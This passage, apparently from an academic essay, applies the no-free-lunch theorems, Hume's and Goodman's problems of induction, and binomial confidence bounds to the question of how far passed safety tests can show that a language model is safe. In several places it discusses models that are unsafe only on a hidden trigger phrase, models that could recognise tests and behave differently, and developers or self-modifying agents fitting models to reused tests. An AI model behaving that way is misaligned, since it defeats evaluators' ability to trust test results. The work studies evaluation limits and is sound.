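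Testing more doesn't remove the limit. LORIA's *No free lunch theorems*, a page from a French computer science laboratory, notes that for any algorithm and any finite sample, there is a data distribution on which the algorithm does poorly, even if it would reach the best possible error with unlimited data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David in which the learner may see the labels of up to half of all the inputs. There is still a situation in which her expected error over all inputs, including those she has seen, is at least 1/4, while another learner makes no errors. Our evaluator could test 524,288 of her 1,048,576 inputs and still face such a situation.

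Wolpert argues that we can't dismiss theorems that average over all possibilities just because the real world isn't random. A further theorem of his averages over priors, meaning probability distributions over the possible labelings. If method A does better than method B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others. Saying that the true prior is not uniform therefore gives no reason to prefer A, and we have to say how it differs from uniform.

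His example uses two rules. The majority rule predicts that every untested input has the label that was most common in the data, and the minority rule predicts the other label. Under a prior on which all inputs are certain to share the same label, the majority rule is always right and the minority rule is always wrong. By the theorem, the minority rule must make up for this by beating a coin toss under some other prior. Because the two rules always disagree, their error rates add up to 1, so the majority rule does worse than a coin toss under that prior.

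Wolpert concludes that the same is true of cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing among learning methods by how well each predicts data held back for checking. Under some priors, choosing the method that did worst on the held-back data works better than choosing at random, while choosing the one that did best does not.

A prior that favors the minority rule would be a curiosity in most fields, but an evaluator can easily describe one. It applies when a developer starts with models that behave badly almost everywhere and corrects them only on a known list of test prompts.

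### What equal weighting assumes

The probability of 1/2, by contrast, depends on the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up Rao and colleagues' 1995 criticism that this distribution describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, credits Carnap with the earlier result that if all yes/no sequences are equally likely, the next case has a probability of 1/2 of being a yes, whatever the frequency of yeses so far.

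The uniform distribution is a very confident view, although it sounds like an admission of ignorance. In the example with 20 features, it implies that the number of unsafe inputs is almost certainly within a few thousand of 524,288, half the total. It gives 10,000 safe verdicts in a row a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

Suppose an evaluator starts out almost sure of this view but allows one chance in a million that the model is safe on every input. Each passed test doubles the odds that the model is safe rather than random. After 20 passes the two are about equally probable, and after 40 the safe model is about a million times more probable. The probability of passing the next test stays at 1/2 forever only for someone who starts out giving regular behavior practically no chance. As with Arvan's time-limited rules, though, passed tests do nothing to rule out a model that is safe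 only on the tested inputs.

For language models we can also show that equal weighting is wrong. A model with eight billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, is a file of 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 1.28 × 10¹¹ different models of this type. Given a fixed standard for what counts as unsafe, each model produces one labeling of the prompts. But the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens have 2 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ possible labelings. A uniform distribution over all labelings therefore puts almost all of its probability on labelings that no model of this size could produce, and a larger computer would not change this.

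This rules out the coin toss, but it gives no reason to expect the model to be safe on untested inputs. A file of the same size could easily hold a model that is unsafe whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to Wolpert's average over priors. They think it repeats the assumption of uniformity one level up, by weighting all priors equally, and they ask why there should be a probability distribution over learning situations at all. Wolpert denies that he assumes a uniform prior. He describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, with no claim about what the world is like or what we should believe. This position is more modest than the one Sterkenburg and Grünwald find in his 1996 paper, where he wrote that users of a learning algorithm have no formal justification for it unless they can show that the true prior suits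 it.

So each side thinks the other has to justify its distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem to have the stronger argument about learning algorithms in general, since Wolpert has given no reason to treat all the possibilities alike. But in a decision about releasing a model, the burden of proof is already on the developer who claims that untested behavior will be safe. She can't meet it by pointing out that nobody has justified the uniform distribution either.

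### Justification relative to a list of hypotheses

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also make a positive proposal, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. On this local view, which Norton shares, each inference can rest on its own assumption.

In machine learning, they say, many standard methods already work this way. Such a method takes two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses that the user supplies. (They call this set a "model", which would be confusing here.) The simplest such method is empirical risk minimization, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. With *M* candidates and *n* independent random examples, the expected error of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *M* / (2*n*)),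 whatever the true labeling is.

Suppose an evaluator lists 1,000 rules about when a model might be unsafe, such as "never", "when the conversation is long" or "when the request is in verse". She tests 10,000 inputs drawn at random and picks the rule with the fewest errors. The bound is √(6.9 / 20,000), or about 0.019, so on average her rule's error rate is at most 1.9 percentage points higher than that of the best rule on her list. Someone who picked the rule with the most errors would end up close to the worst rule on the list. These two procedures don't seem equally justified.

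Sterkenburg and Grünwald show in an appendix that this guarantee is compatible with all methods having an average error of 1/2 under the uniform distribution. When the bound is tight and the two measures of error nearly agree, both results can hold only if every candidate has an error close to 1/2. The method still finds nearly the best candidate, but no candidate on any list we could write down would do much better than chance.

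The guarantee only covers how the chosen rule compares with the others on the list. If the model misbehaves under a condition that appears in none of the 1,000 rules, the evaluator gets the least bad of the wrong answers. A margin of 1.9 points is also very coarse when failures matter at a rate of one in a million. And she has to justify the list, which will take another inductive argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They conclude that the theorems don't deepen Hume's problem and that the question of ultimate justification goes back to it. This seems right. As in the discussion of Goodman, the evaluator has a short list of rival hypotheses and needs good reasons to trust it.

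### Structure in real problems

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, go further in dismissing the theorems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string with a pattern has a short program, while a random one usually has no program much shorter than itself. By a counting argument, at most one string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more, and at most one in about 10³⁰ by 100 bits. A uniform distribution over data sets therefore puts almost all its probability on data with no pattern to learn.

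Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on two standard collections of labeled images and on several tables of data, then used the networks to compress the labels. On most of the data sets, the compressed labels, the compressed network and the code together took up much less space than the original labels, which is extremely strong evidence that those labels were not random. They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, that no model can do appreciably better than guessing if the labels are random and the data set is large enough compared with the model.

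In another experiment, they took tables from unrelated areas, such as clicks on advertisements and airline delays, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column. They then trained a type of network designed for photographs on these pictures. The network predicted well, although the pictures had no spatial structure. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of this success. They explain this by proposing that real problems from very different areas tend to have low complexity, and that neural networks are biased toward low-complexity solutions. They answer "Not directly" to the question of whether the theorems matter for building real systems.

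Their evidence concerns whether a learner does well on new inputs of the same type. They distinguish such inputs from adversarial inputs and inputs from a different distribution, and a trained model may fail on both of these even though the problem was learnable. Safety evaluators worry mostly about these two types. Structure in the world makes it very unlikely that a model's behavior varies at random from prompt to prompt. But a bad rule can be as orderly as a good one. For example, "grue" takes only a few more words to define than "green".

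Similar doubts apply to the limit on methods. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* compares it with the computer science result that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Programmers can still choose programs that do stop, or limit how long a program may run. In the same way, developers could build models of a type that evaluators know how to judge, and they would then not need an evaluation method that is valid for all possible models. The theorems don't settle whether today's language models are of that type.

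### When the tests come before the model

The theorem with the average of 1/2 matters only if we accept equal weighting, but the worst-case theorem doesn't use weights. For any finite set of tests that leaves some input out, there is a function that passes every test and fails on the rest. This is true however the world is structured. How much it matters depends on how likely a developer is to end up with such a model, which depends heavily on the order of events.

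Suppose the model's weights are final before the evaluator picks any test inputs, and the model is unsafe on 1% of the inputs in our example, about 10,486 of them. The evaluator then picks 10,000 inputs at random. The model would pass on some sets of 10,000 inputs, but the chance that she draws one of them is about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Now suppose the order is reversed. The evaluator tests the same model on her 10,000 inputs and reports about 100 failures, and the developer trains the model further on those 100 inputs. If this training corrects the model's behavior on those inputs and changes nothing else, the model will pass all 10,000 tests when she runs them again, but it will still be unsafe on about 10,386 inputs, or 0.99%. The model doesn't need luck to pass, because the tests determined which failures the training removed.

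In practice, training on 100 failures would probably correct many similar ones. But repeating the test can't show how many, since the model would get the same perfect score whether the training corrected 100 unsafe inputs or all 10,486. A new random sample would distinguish the two cases, because the evaluator would expect 99 failures in the first and none in the second.

Selection has a milder effect than training. Suppose a developer makes *M* versions of a model before anybody draws the tests, and keeps one that passes. A version with a failure rate of at least ε passes all *n* random tests with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one such version passes is at most *M*(1−ε)ⁿ. With 20,000 tests and a single version, a perfect score rules out failure rates above about 0.023% with 99% confidence. With 100 million versions, the bound rises to about 0.12%, which is only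 five times weaker.

Goldblum and colleagues make the same point about accuracy scores. They say that if someone uses 20,000 examples to choose the best of 100 million classifiers, there is a more than 99% chance that the chosen classifier's error on new data is less than 3.4 percentage points higher than its error on those examples. Their formula yields 2.4 points, so the claim still holds. They use this to explain a finding by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for popular image benchmarks. The ranking of the best models stayed nearly the same on the new images, even though researchers had been comparing models on the old ones for years.

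This calculation breaks down when the developer uses the test results to adjust the weights. In the extreme case, the developer is in effect choosing among all possible settings of the weights, and *M* is 2 to the power of 1.28 × 10¹¹ for the model with eight billion weights. With 20,000 tests, the bound on the failure rate is then more than four million, which gives no information because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

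Real development falls somewhere between picking a version and training directly on the tests. Developers retrain after they see failures, and public test questions can end up in the next model's training text. A model that can recognize tests could produce the same gap even if no developer intended it. An evaluator can't tell from the bound alone how far this has gone. She can avoid the question by drawing new inputs after the weights are final and keeping them private, which restores the favorable order of events. Her result then applies to the distribution she drew them from.

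### Hume's problem or Goodman's

Philosophers disagree about which old argument the theorems make precise. Schurz, in *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, says that Wolpert's theorem can count as a mathematical proof of Hume's skepticism about induction. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, calls the link to Hume a mistake. He argues that the theorems correspond to Goodman's riddle, and supports this by sketching a formal version of the riddle in the style of the theorems.

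Schurz's reading is partly right, because for any learning rule the theorems supply the contrary cases that the first half of Hume's dilemma relies on. But as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, the skeptical conclusion also needs the second half, the charge of circularity. The theorems concern what we can prove without experience and have no bearing on that charge, so it is too strong to call them a proof of the skeptical conclusion.

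The theorems assume some of what Hume doubted, which supports Lauc's reading. In the classification example, one fixed labeling covers all inputs, seen and unseen. The learner's difficulty is that a huge number of labelings agree with her data and she has no rule for choosing among them, which is Goodman's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also connect the theorems to Goodman's problem. Goodman tried to say which extrapolations are proper, whereas the theorems treat all of them alike.

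Goodman's version is more useful to an evaluator because the function she is studying has fixed weights and will not change, but she doesn't know which function it is.

### Meta-induction

Schurz accepts the theorem but thinks induction still has a justification. He applies induction to methods of prediction. A meta-inductivist tracks how well several methods predict the same sequence of events and bases her own predictions on their records. In the simplest version, she copies whichever method has the best record so far, but if two methods take turns being right, she may always switch too late. Schurz defends a weighted strategy that avoids this by blending the methods' predictions. In the long run it is guaranteed to roughly match the best method, whatever the events are, and the proof assumes no regularity in the world.

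Bakshi (2025) criticizes the meta-inductive approach in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* and sets out Schurz's argument for it in two steps. The first is the mathematical claim that meta-induction is optimal. The second is the empirical claim that ordinary induction has had the best record in our world, so a meta-inductivist should now follow it. Schurz thinks this reliance on experience avoids Hume's circle because the rule of following the best record already has its own justification.

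Wolpert argues that meta-induction can have an advantage even though all methods are equal on average, because the theorems compare two methods' separate averages, while Schurz's result compares the methods history by history. In the oatmeal table, both methods make 12 mistakes in total. "Same as yesterday" is one mistake behind "always tasty" in three histories but never further behind, while "always tasty" is two mistakes behind in the history NNN. This is a reason to choose "same as yesterday" for someone who most wants to avoid falling far behind a rival method, but not for someone who cares only about the average.

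Wolpert agrees that this type of advantage is real and calls it a free lunch, but he denies that it solves Hume's problem. Conventional Bayesian decision theory ranks methods by their expected results, and by that standard an advantage in direct comparison gives no reason to prefer a method. He therefore calls Schurz's reasoning "subtle and rich but ultimately flawed".

He also attributes to Schurz a prior that is uniform over frequencies. In the three-day example, this prior would make zero, one, two and three tasty days equally likely. TTT would then have a probability of 1/4, while TTN would have 1/12, because the 1/4 for two tasty days is split equally among TTN, TNT and NTT. After two tasty days the chance of a third would be 3/4, so induction works under this prior. Wolpert objects that statistical physics uses a uniform distribution over patterns, not frequencies, with great success.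 Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that he never favored such a prior and that meta-induction isn't tied to any particular one. He seems to be right that it isn't tied to one, since the long-run guarantee holds for every sequence of events and needs no prior. Whether that guarantee gives a reason for belief depends on whether we should care about direct comparisons as well as averages, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

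A developer could apply this idea by recording the forecasts of several evaluation methods, comparing them with the incidents that occur after release, and gradually giving more weight to the methods that forecast best. One difficulty is that people keep inventing new evaluation methods. Sterkenburg argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can cope with a growing pool of strategies. A second difficulty is that the guarantee covers success over a long series of predictions, so any particular prediction can still be wrong. The developer would learn which methods to trust partly by releasing models that some of them had wrongly passed, which is acceptable for minor failures but not for a failure that must not happen even once.

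## How low a failure rate can a run of passed tests establish?

Despite the no-free-lunch theorems, an evaluator is in a favorable position in one case, when she draws her tests at random after the model's weights are final. If the model passes every test, she can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate for the distribution she drew from. With a test set of the usual size, that limit is still high enough to allow many failures, given how often people will use the model.

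### The 3/n bound

Let *p* be the failure rate on the test distribution. The model passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the evaluator rules out every *p* that would give a perfect score less than a 5% chance. Her upper limit is therefore the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the bound in 1983.

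| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

The 520 in the top row is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The last column multiplies the limit by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same conversion and notes that models with similar benchmark scores may differ in expected failures by orders of magnitude.

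The 300,000 is an upper limit based on 10,000 passed tests, and the true number could be zero. Going from 95% to 99% confidence only raises the limit from 3/*n* to 4.6/*n*, but lowering the limit tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many passed tests.

The 95% describes the method. If evaluators use it on many models, at most 5% of their limits will be too low. The 95% doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of failing less often than its limit. That probability would depend on a prior.

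*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is a good example of how to report a test run with no failures. Language models translated descriptions into a formal engineering language and corrected their output until it met the standard, which worked in all 604 cases. The paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mixture of four systems, and warns that this doesn't extend to arbitrary inputs.

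### When the model fails some tests

If the model fails *k* of the *n* tests, the evaluator asks how large *p* could be before *k* or fewer failures would become a 5% coincidence. The answer is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which dates from 1934. It is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. With *k* = 0 this is the equation above. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.030% with no failures, 0.047% with one, 0.063% with two and 0.170% with ten. An evaluator who wants to show a rate below one in a million and sees a single failure along the way needs about 4.7 million tests instead of 3 million.

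Kaur shows that the failure rates being compared determine whether one failure is stronger evidence than none. People often assume that one failure is always much stronger. Suppose we run 520 tests to learn whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no failures divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, which is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54. With 520 tests, the two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower rate is half that.

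Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper–Pearson method to repeated outputs from a single prompt. They use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, so *n* outputs with no failures give an upper bound of about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The interval's lower end is then zero, so it can't show that a model does sometimes fail. Their main contribution is a search method that finds harmful continuations and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound that can be above zero even when no sampled output fails. These bounds all apply to one prompt at a time.

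### How much the prior carries

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a probability distribution over *p* and updates it as test results come in. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic choice treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *k* failures in *n* tests, the probability that the next test fails is then (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. After 10,000 passes with no failures, it gives 1/10,002, or about 0.01%.

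The rule extends to longer runs of future uses. With this prior, the probability of passing *n* tests in a row is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability that *m* further uses all go well, given *n* passes, is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 10,000 passes, there is about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 uses all go well and about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the next billion do.

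Laplace's prior is unreasonable for a real model, since it gives a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time. But the answer depends heavily on which prior we use instead. The table shows three priors and the resulting chance of a billion uses without a failure.

| Belief before testing | Chance before the tests | Chance after 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
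| 50%: the model never fails. 50%: every rate is equally likely | 50% | 99.99% |
| 50%: the model never fails. 50%: it fails only on a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million | 50% | 50.25% |

"Never fails" here means a failure rate too low to matter over a billion uses. All three evaluators saw the same tests. In the second row, the tests are strong evidence for a perfect model because they nearly rule out the only alternative. In the third row, they are almost no evidence that the trigger is absent, because 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance, (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, of missing a trigger that appears once in a million prompts. Over a billion uses, that trigger would turn up about a thousand times.

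In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked through a similar case for programs that run continuously. They assumed a constant failure rate per hour and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After any period without failure, such an observer should give even odds that the program will run for the same length of time again without failing. They then asked what someone would have to believe before testing to give a program a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after seeing it run for only a thousand without failure. One prior that works already gave the program a 46% chance, so the thousand hours of testing added only four percentage points. The other priors they tried were more optimistic still.

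Littlewood and Strigini also apply the rule of succession to development methods. If a company has built five products by the same method and all five were reliable enough, the chance that the sixth will be is 6/7. An AI developer could argue in the same way from earlier models that passed the same tests and then behaved well, but five such models would still leave a one in seven chance that the next one falls short. They think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

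### Where the i.i.d. assumption enters

The evaluator uses the i.i.d. assumption at one step in deriving 3/*n*, when she multiplies *n* pass probabilities to get (1 − *p*)ⁿ. These probabilities are all equal because the tests are identically distributed. The model may be much more likely to fail on some prompts than on others, but as long as she draws each prompt from the same distribution, each test has the same overall probability *p* of failing. She can multiply the probabilities because the tests are independent.

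An evaluator can make this assumption true by choosing test inputs at random. If she has a log of 50 million past requests and picks 10,000 with a random number generator, the bound holds for the log however strangely the model behaves. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control programs trained by trial and error, meets the condition by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every test run. In Nazeri and colleagues' work, the condition holds automatically because the sampling procedure generates each output separately.

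The prompts in a hand-written benchmark are not a random sample. The 3/*n* bound still holds if *p* is the average failure rate over those *n* prompts. The product of *n* pass probabilities with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so the chance of passing every test is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. But the bound then applies only to those exact prompts, which very few users will send.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify inferring an expected score on new data from a benchmark score. The data must be independent of the model, i.i.d., and numerous enough. They add that each condition has weaker versions. For example, a random sample from a finite population, such as the log of past requests, can replace i.i.d. draws.

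### Exchangeability

Nobody can sample from future requests, so to apply her bound to them, the evaluator needs an assumption that links them to the tests. The weakest natural one is exchangeability. A sequence of results is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. For tested and untested inputs, this means that knowing which inputs she tested doesn't help predict where the model fails.

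If the results of 10,000 tests and the first real use are exchangeable, the probability that the model passes every test and then fails in use is at most 1/10,001. This outcome requires exactly one failure among the 10,001 results, in last place, and a single failure is equally likely to be in any place. The bound needs no prior over *p* and no other assumption about how prompts arise.

For an evaluator, the assumption of exchangeability plays the role of Hume's Uniformity Principle, and his objection applies to it unchanged. The passed tests can't show that the next input is exchangeable with them. Goodman's rival hypotheses also violate this assumption. If the model refuses harmful requests only until date *T*, its failures all come at the end, and reordering the results would change their probability. An evaluator who treats the results as exchangeable has therefore given every such time-limited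 rule a probability of zero before testing.

Exchangeability is also not quite enough. The bound of 1/10,001 applies to the chance, judged before testing, that 10,000 passes will be followed by a failure. It doesn't limit the chance of a failure once the 10,000 passes have been observed. The coin-toss universe of the no-free-lunch theorems is perfectly exchangeable, yet after 10,000 passes the next input still has a 1/2 chance of failing. Bruno de Finetti proved that treating an endless sequence of yes/no results as exchangeable is equivalent to treating them as i.i.d. with an unknown rate *p* and a prior over *p*. If *p* is the failure rate, someone certain that it is 1/2 will keep that estimate however many tests are passed, whereas someone whose prior allows for low values will lower their estimate as passes accumulate. So the inference from tests to use needs both exchangeability and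 a prior that allows for low failure rates.

### Prompts that nearly repeat each other

Random drawing protects an evaluator from several problems common in real test sets, the most common of which is probably repetition. Suppose a set of 10,000 prompts consists of 200 basic requests, each in 50 wordings. If the model treats all the wordings of a request alike, the evaluator has in effect run only 200 tests, and her upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

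For intermediate cases, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 25.5, so the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 390 independent ones. Several answers to the same prompt also form a group, and GYROval quotes Miller's warning that pooling them violates the assumption of independent draws.

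The correlation between test questions can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation between questions on the same rule was 0.896. That makes the design effect about 40 and the effective sample size about 130, which implies that the benchmark has roughly 5,200 questions in total. Three leading models that scored within one point of each other were statistically indistinguishable.

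The evaluator would normally estimate ρ from how failures cluster, but a perfect score leaves her no failures to use. She can avoid the estimate by counting each request and its wordings as a single test. If she drew the basic requests at random and the model passed every wording of all 200, she can put an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the share of requests with at least one failing wording. The failure rate over all wordings can't be higher than that share. This limit is pessimistic if wordings of the same request produce different results, as they did in the models that Angell and colleagues tested. If every output in their study had been harmless, this method would have supported a limit of about 1% for new requests of the same type, because the millions of outputs came from just 313 requests.

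So it matters what a developer counts as one test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines published results at or near zero from several AI developers. The OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, each attempted 30 times. A Google report on its Gemini models counted a task as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can go directly into the 3/*n* formula. Some reports give "0%" with no denominator, and 49 failures in 10,000 would also round to 0%. The paper examines only one claim per developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices are.

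### Graders that miss failures

The formulas so far count true failures, but an evaluator usually sees only the failures that her grader flags. Let *s* be the grader's *sensitivity*, the probability that it flags an output that really is unacceptable. A test then produces a correct flag with probability *sp*, and a run with no flags supports

(1 − *sp*)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, or *p* ≤ about 3/(*sn*).

This limit still holds if the grader raises false alarms, because they only make a run without flags less likely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general flagged rate as *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*), where the *specificity* *c* is the probability that the grader leaves an acceptable output unflagged.

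Sensitivity can be poor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that language models grading customer transactions handled by AI agents recognized about a fifth of the types of failure. With *s* = 0.2, 10,000 passes support an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate, or up to 1.5 million failures in a billion uses. This limit is rough because the paper measured recall by type of failure, not by individual output.

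The usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the relation above for *p*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. But the estimator breaks down when the grader flags nothing, as in a run of passed tests, because it then returns zero or a negative number whatever the grader's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a 0% flagged rate can't bound the true rate without independent human labels.

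We can still calculate a limit with such labels. Suppose people collect 100 outputs that they agree are failures, and the grader flags 80. For 95% confidence overall, the evaluator allows a 2.5% chance of error for the grader's sensitivity and 2.5% for the test run. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on sensitivity is then about 0.71, and the numerator for the test run rises from 3 to 3.7. Her upper limit on the failure rate is 3.7/(0.71 × 10,000), or 0.052%, compared with 0.03% for a perfect grader.

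The 100 failures probably come from another model, since the model under test has just passed everything. Using them requires assuming that the grader makes errors at the same rate on different models, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. This is another inductive assumption, and it seems least safe for a new model whose failures are subtler than those of the old one.

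### Tests that the developer uses again

Choosing among versions of a model that existed before the tests raises the limit on the failure rate only slightly, as in the calculation with 100 million versions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this to pick instructions for a guardrail, a language model that screens inputs for attacks. With *N* candidate instructions, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit for each at an error level *N* times smaller, so that all the limits hold at once. For candidates with no failures, the limit rises from 3/*n* to ln(*N*/0.05)/*n*. With 100 candidates and 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.076%. The proof requires the candidates to be fixed before anyone uses the certification data.

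Tuning against the results breaks that condition, but we can still bound the failure rate if the developer learns little from each round. Suppose he repeatedly modifies the model, and each time the evaluator runs the same 10,000 private tests and tells him only whether it passed them all. After *r* rounds there are at most 2ʳ possible sequences of answers, so his procedure could have ended in at most 2ʳ different models. Putting *N* = 2ʳ into the formula gives a limit of about (3 + 0.7*r*)/*n*. After 100 rounds, the limit is 0.72%, about 24 times the limit for a fresh test set.

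If she instead tells him how many tests the model failed, each answer has 10,001 possible values, and after 100 rounds the limit is about 9%. If she shows him the failed prompts, this method gives no useful limit, and the only remedy is a new sample. These figures are worst cases, and reuse would usually distort the results far less if the developer weren't trying to fit the tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka also argue that reuse doesn't always invalidate the inference but can require a much larger sample.

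The problem grows when the developer is an AI system that runs many rounds without supervision. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses agents that modify themselves and check the changes on benchmarks they have used before. For pass/fail tests, it bounds each improvement with two Clopper–Pearson limits, one on how often the old and new versions get different results and one on how often the new version is the one that passes when they differ. The derivation still assumes i.i.d. results.

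### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the 3/*n* problem long before language models. In civil aviation, a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing it would take to show that software meets this standard. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

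This limit still applies when testers find and fix bugs. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-type command and control system whose testers repaired each fault as they found it. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

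Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does at least as well, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. If the cars were 20% better than human drivers, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

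Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Strigini defends this argument and names its premise, "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Developers who update their driving software every month or replace a language model twice a year don't satisfy that premise.

Language models are much easier to test than aircraft or cars, because an evaluator can run thousands of prompts at once and can realistically collect three million outputs. Software testing had also become easier by the time Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on it after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the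 fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the limit for a system depends on how much evidence people can collect about it.

Their earlier paper mentions a way to reduce the evidence needed. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, designers were not to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and were to get the rest of the required safety from separate protection. An AI developer might likewise add a filter that checks the model's outputs. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses and the filter misses one failure in 100, together they seem to fail once in a million uses.

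That multiplication assumes that the filter's misses are unrelated to the type of failure the model produces. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this kind of assumption by running 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. A subtle harmful request could be hard for the model and its filter in the same way.

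Without independence, we can say only that the model and filter together fail no more often than the model alone, once in 10,000 outputs. To establish a lower rate, the evaluator can test the filter on the model's own failures. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, she needs 300 failures, all of which the filter catches. At one failure per 10,000 outputs, collecting them takes three million outputs, as many as she would need to establish a rate of one in a million directly. She can use fewer only if she accepts a further assumption, for example that failures too rare to observe follow a pattern visible in more common ones.

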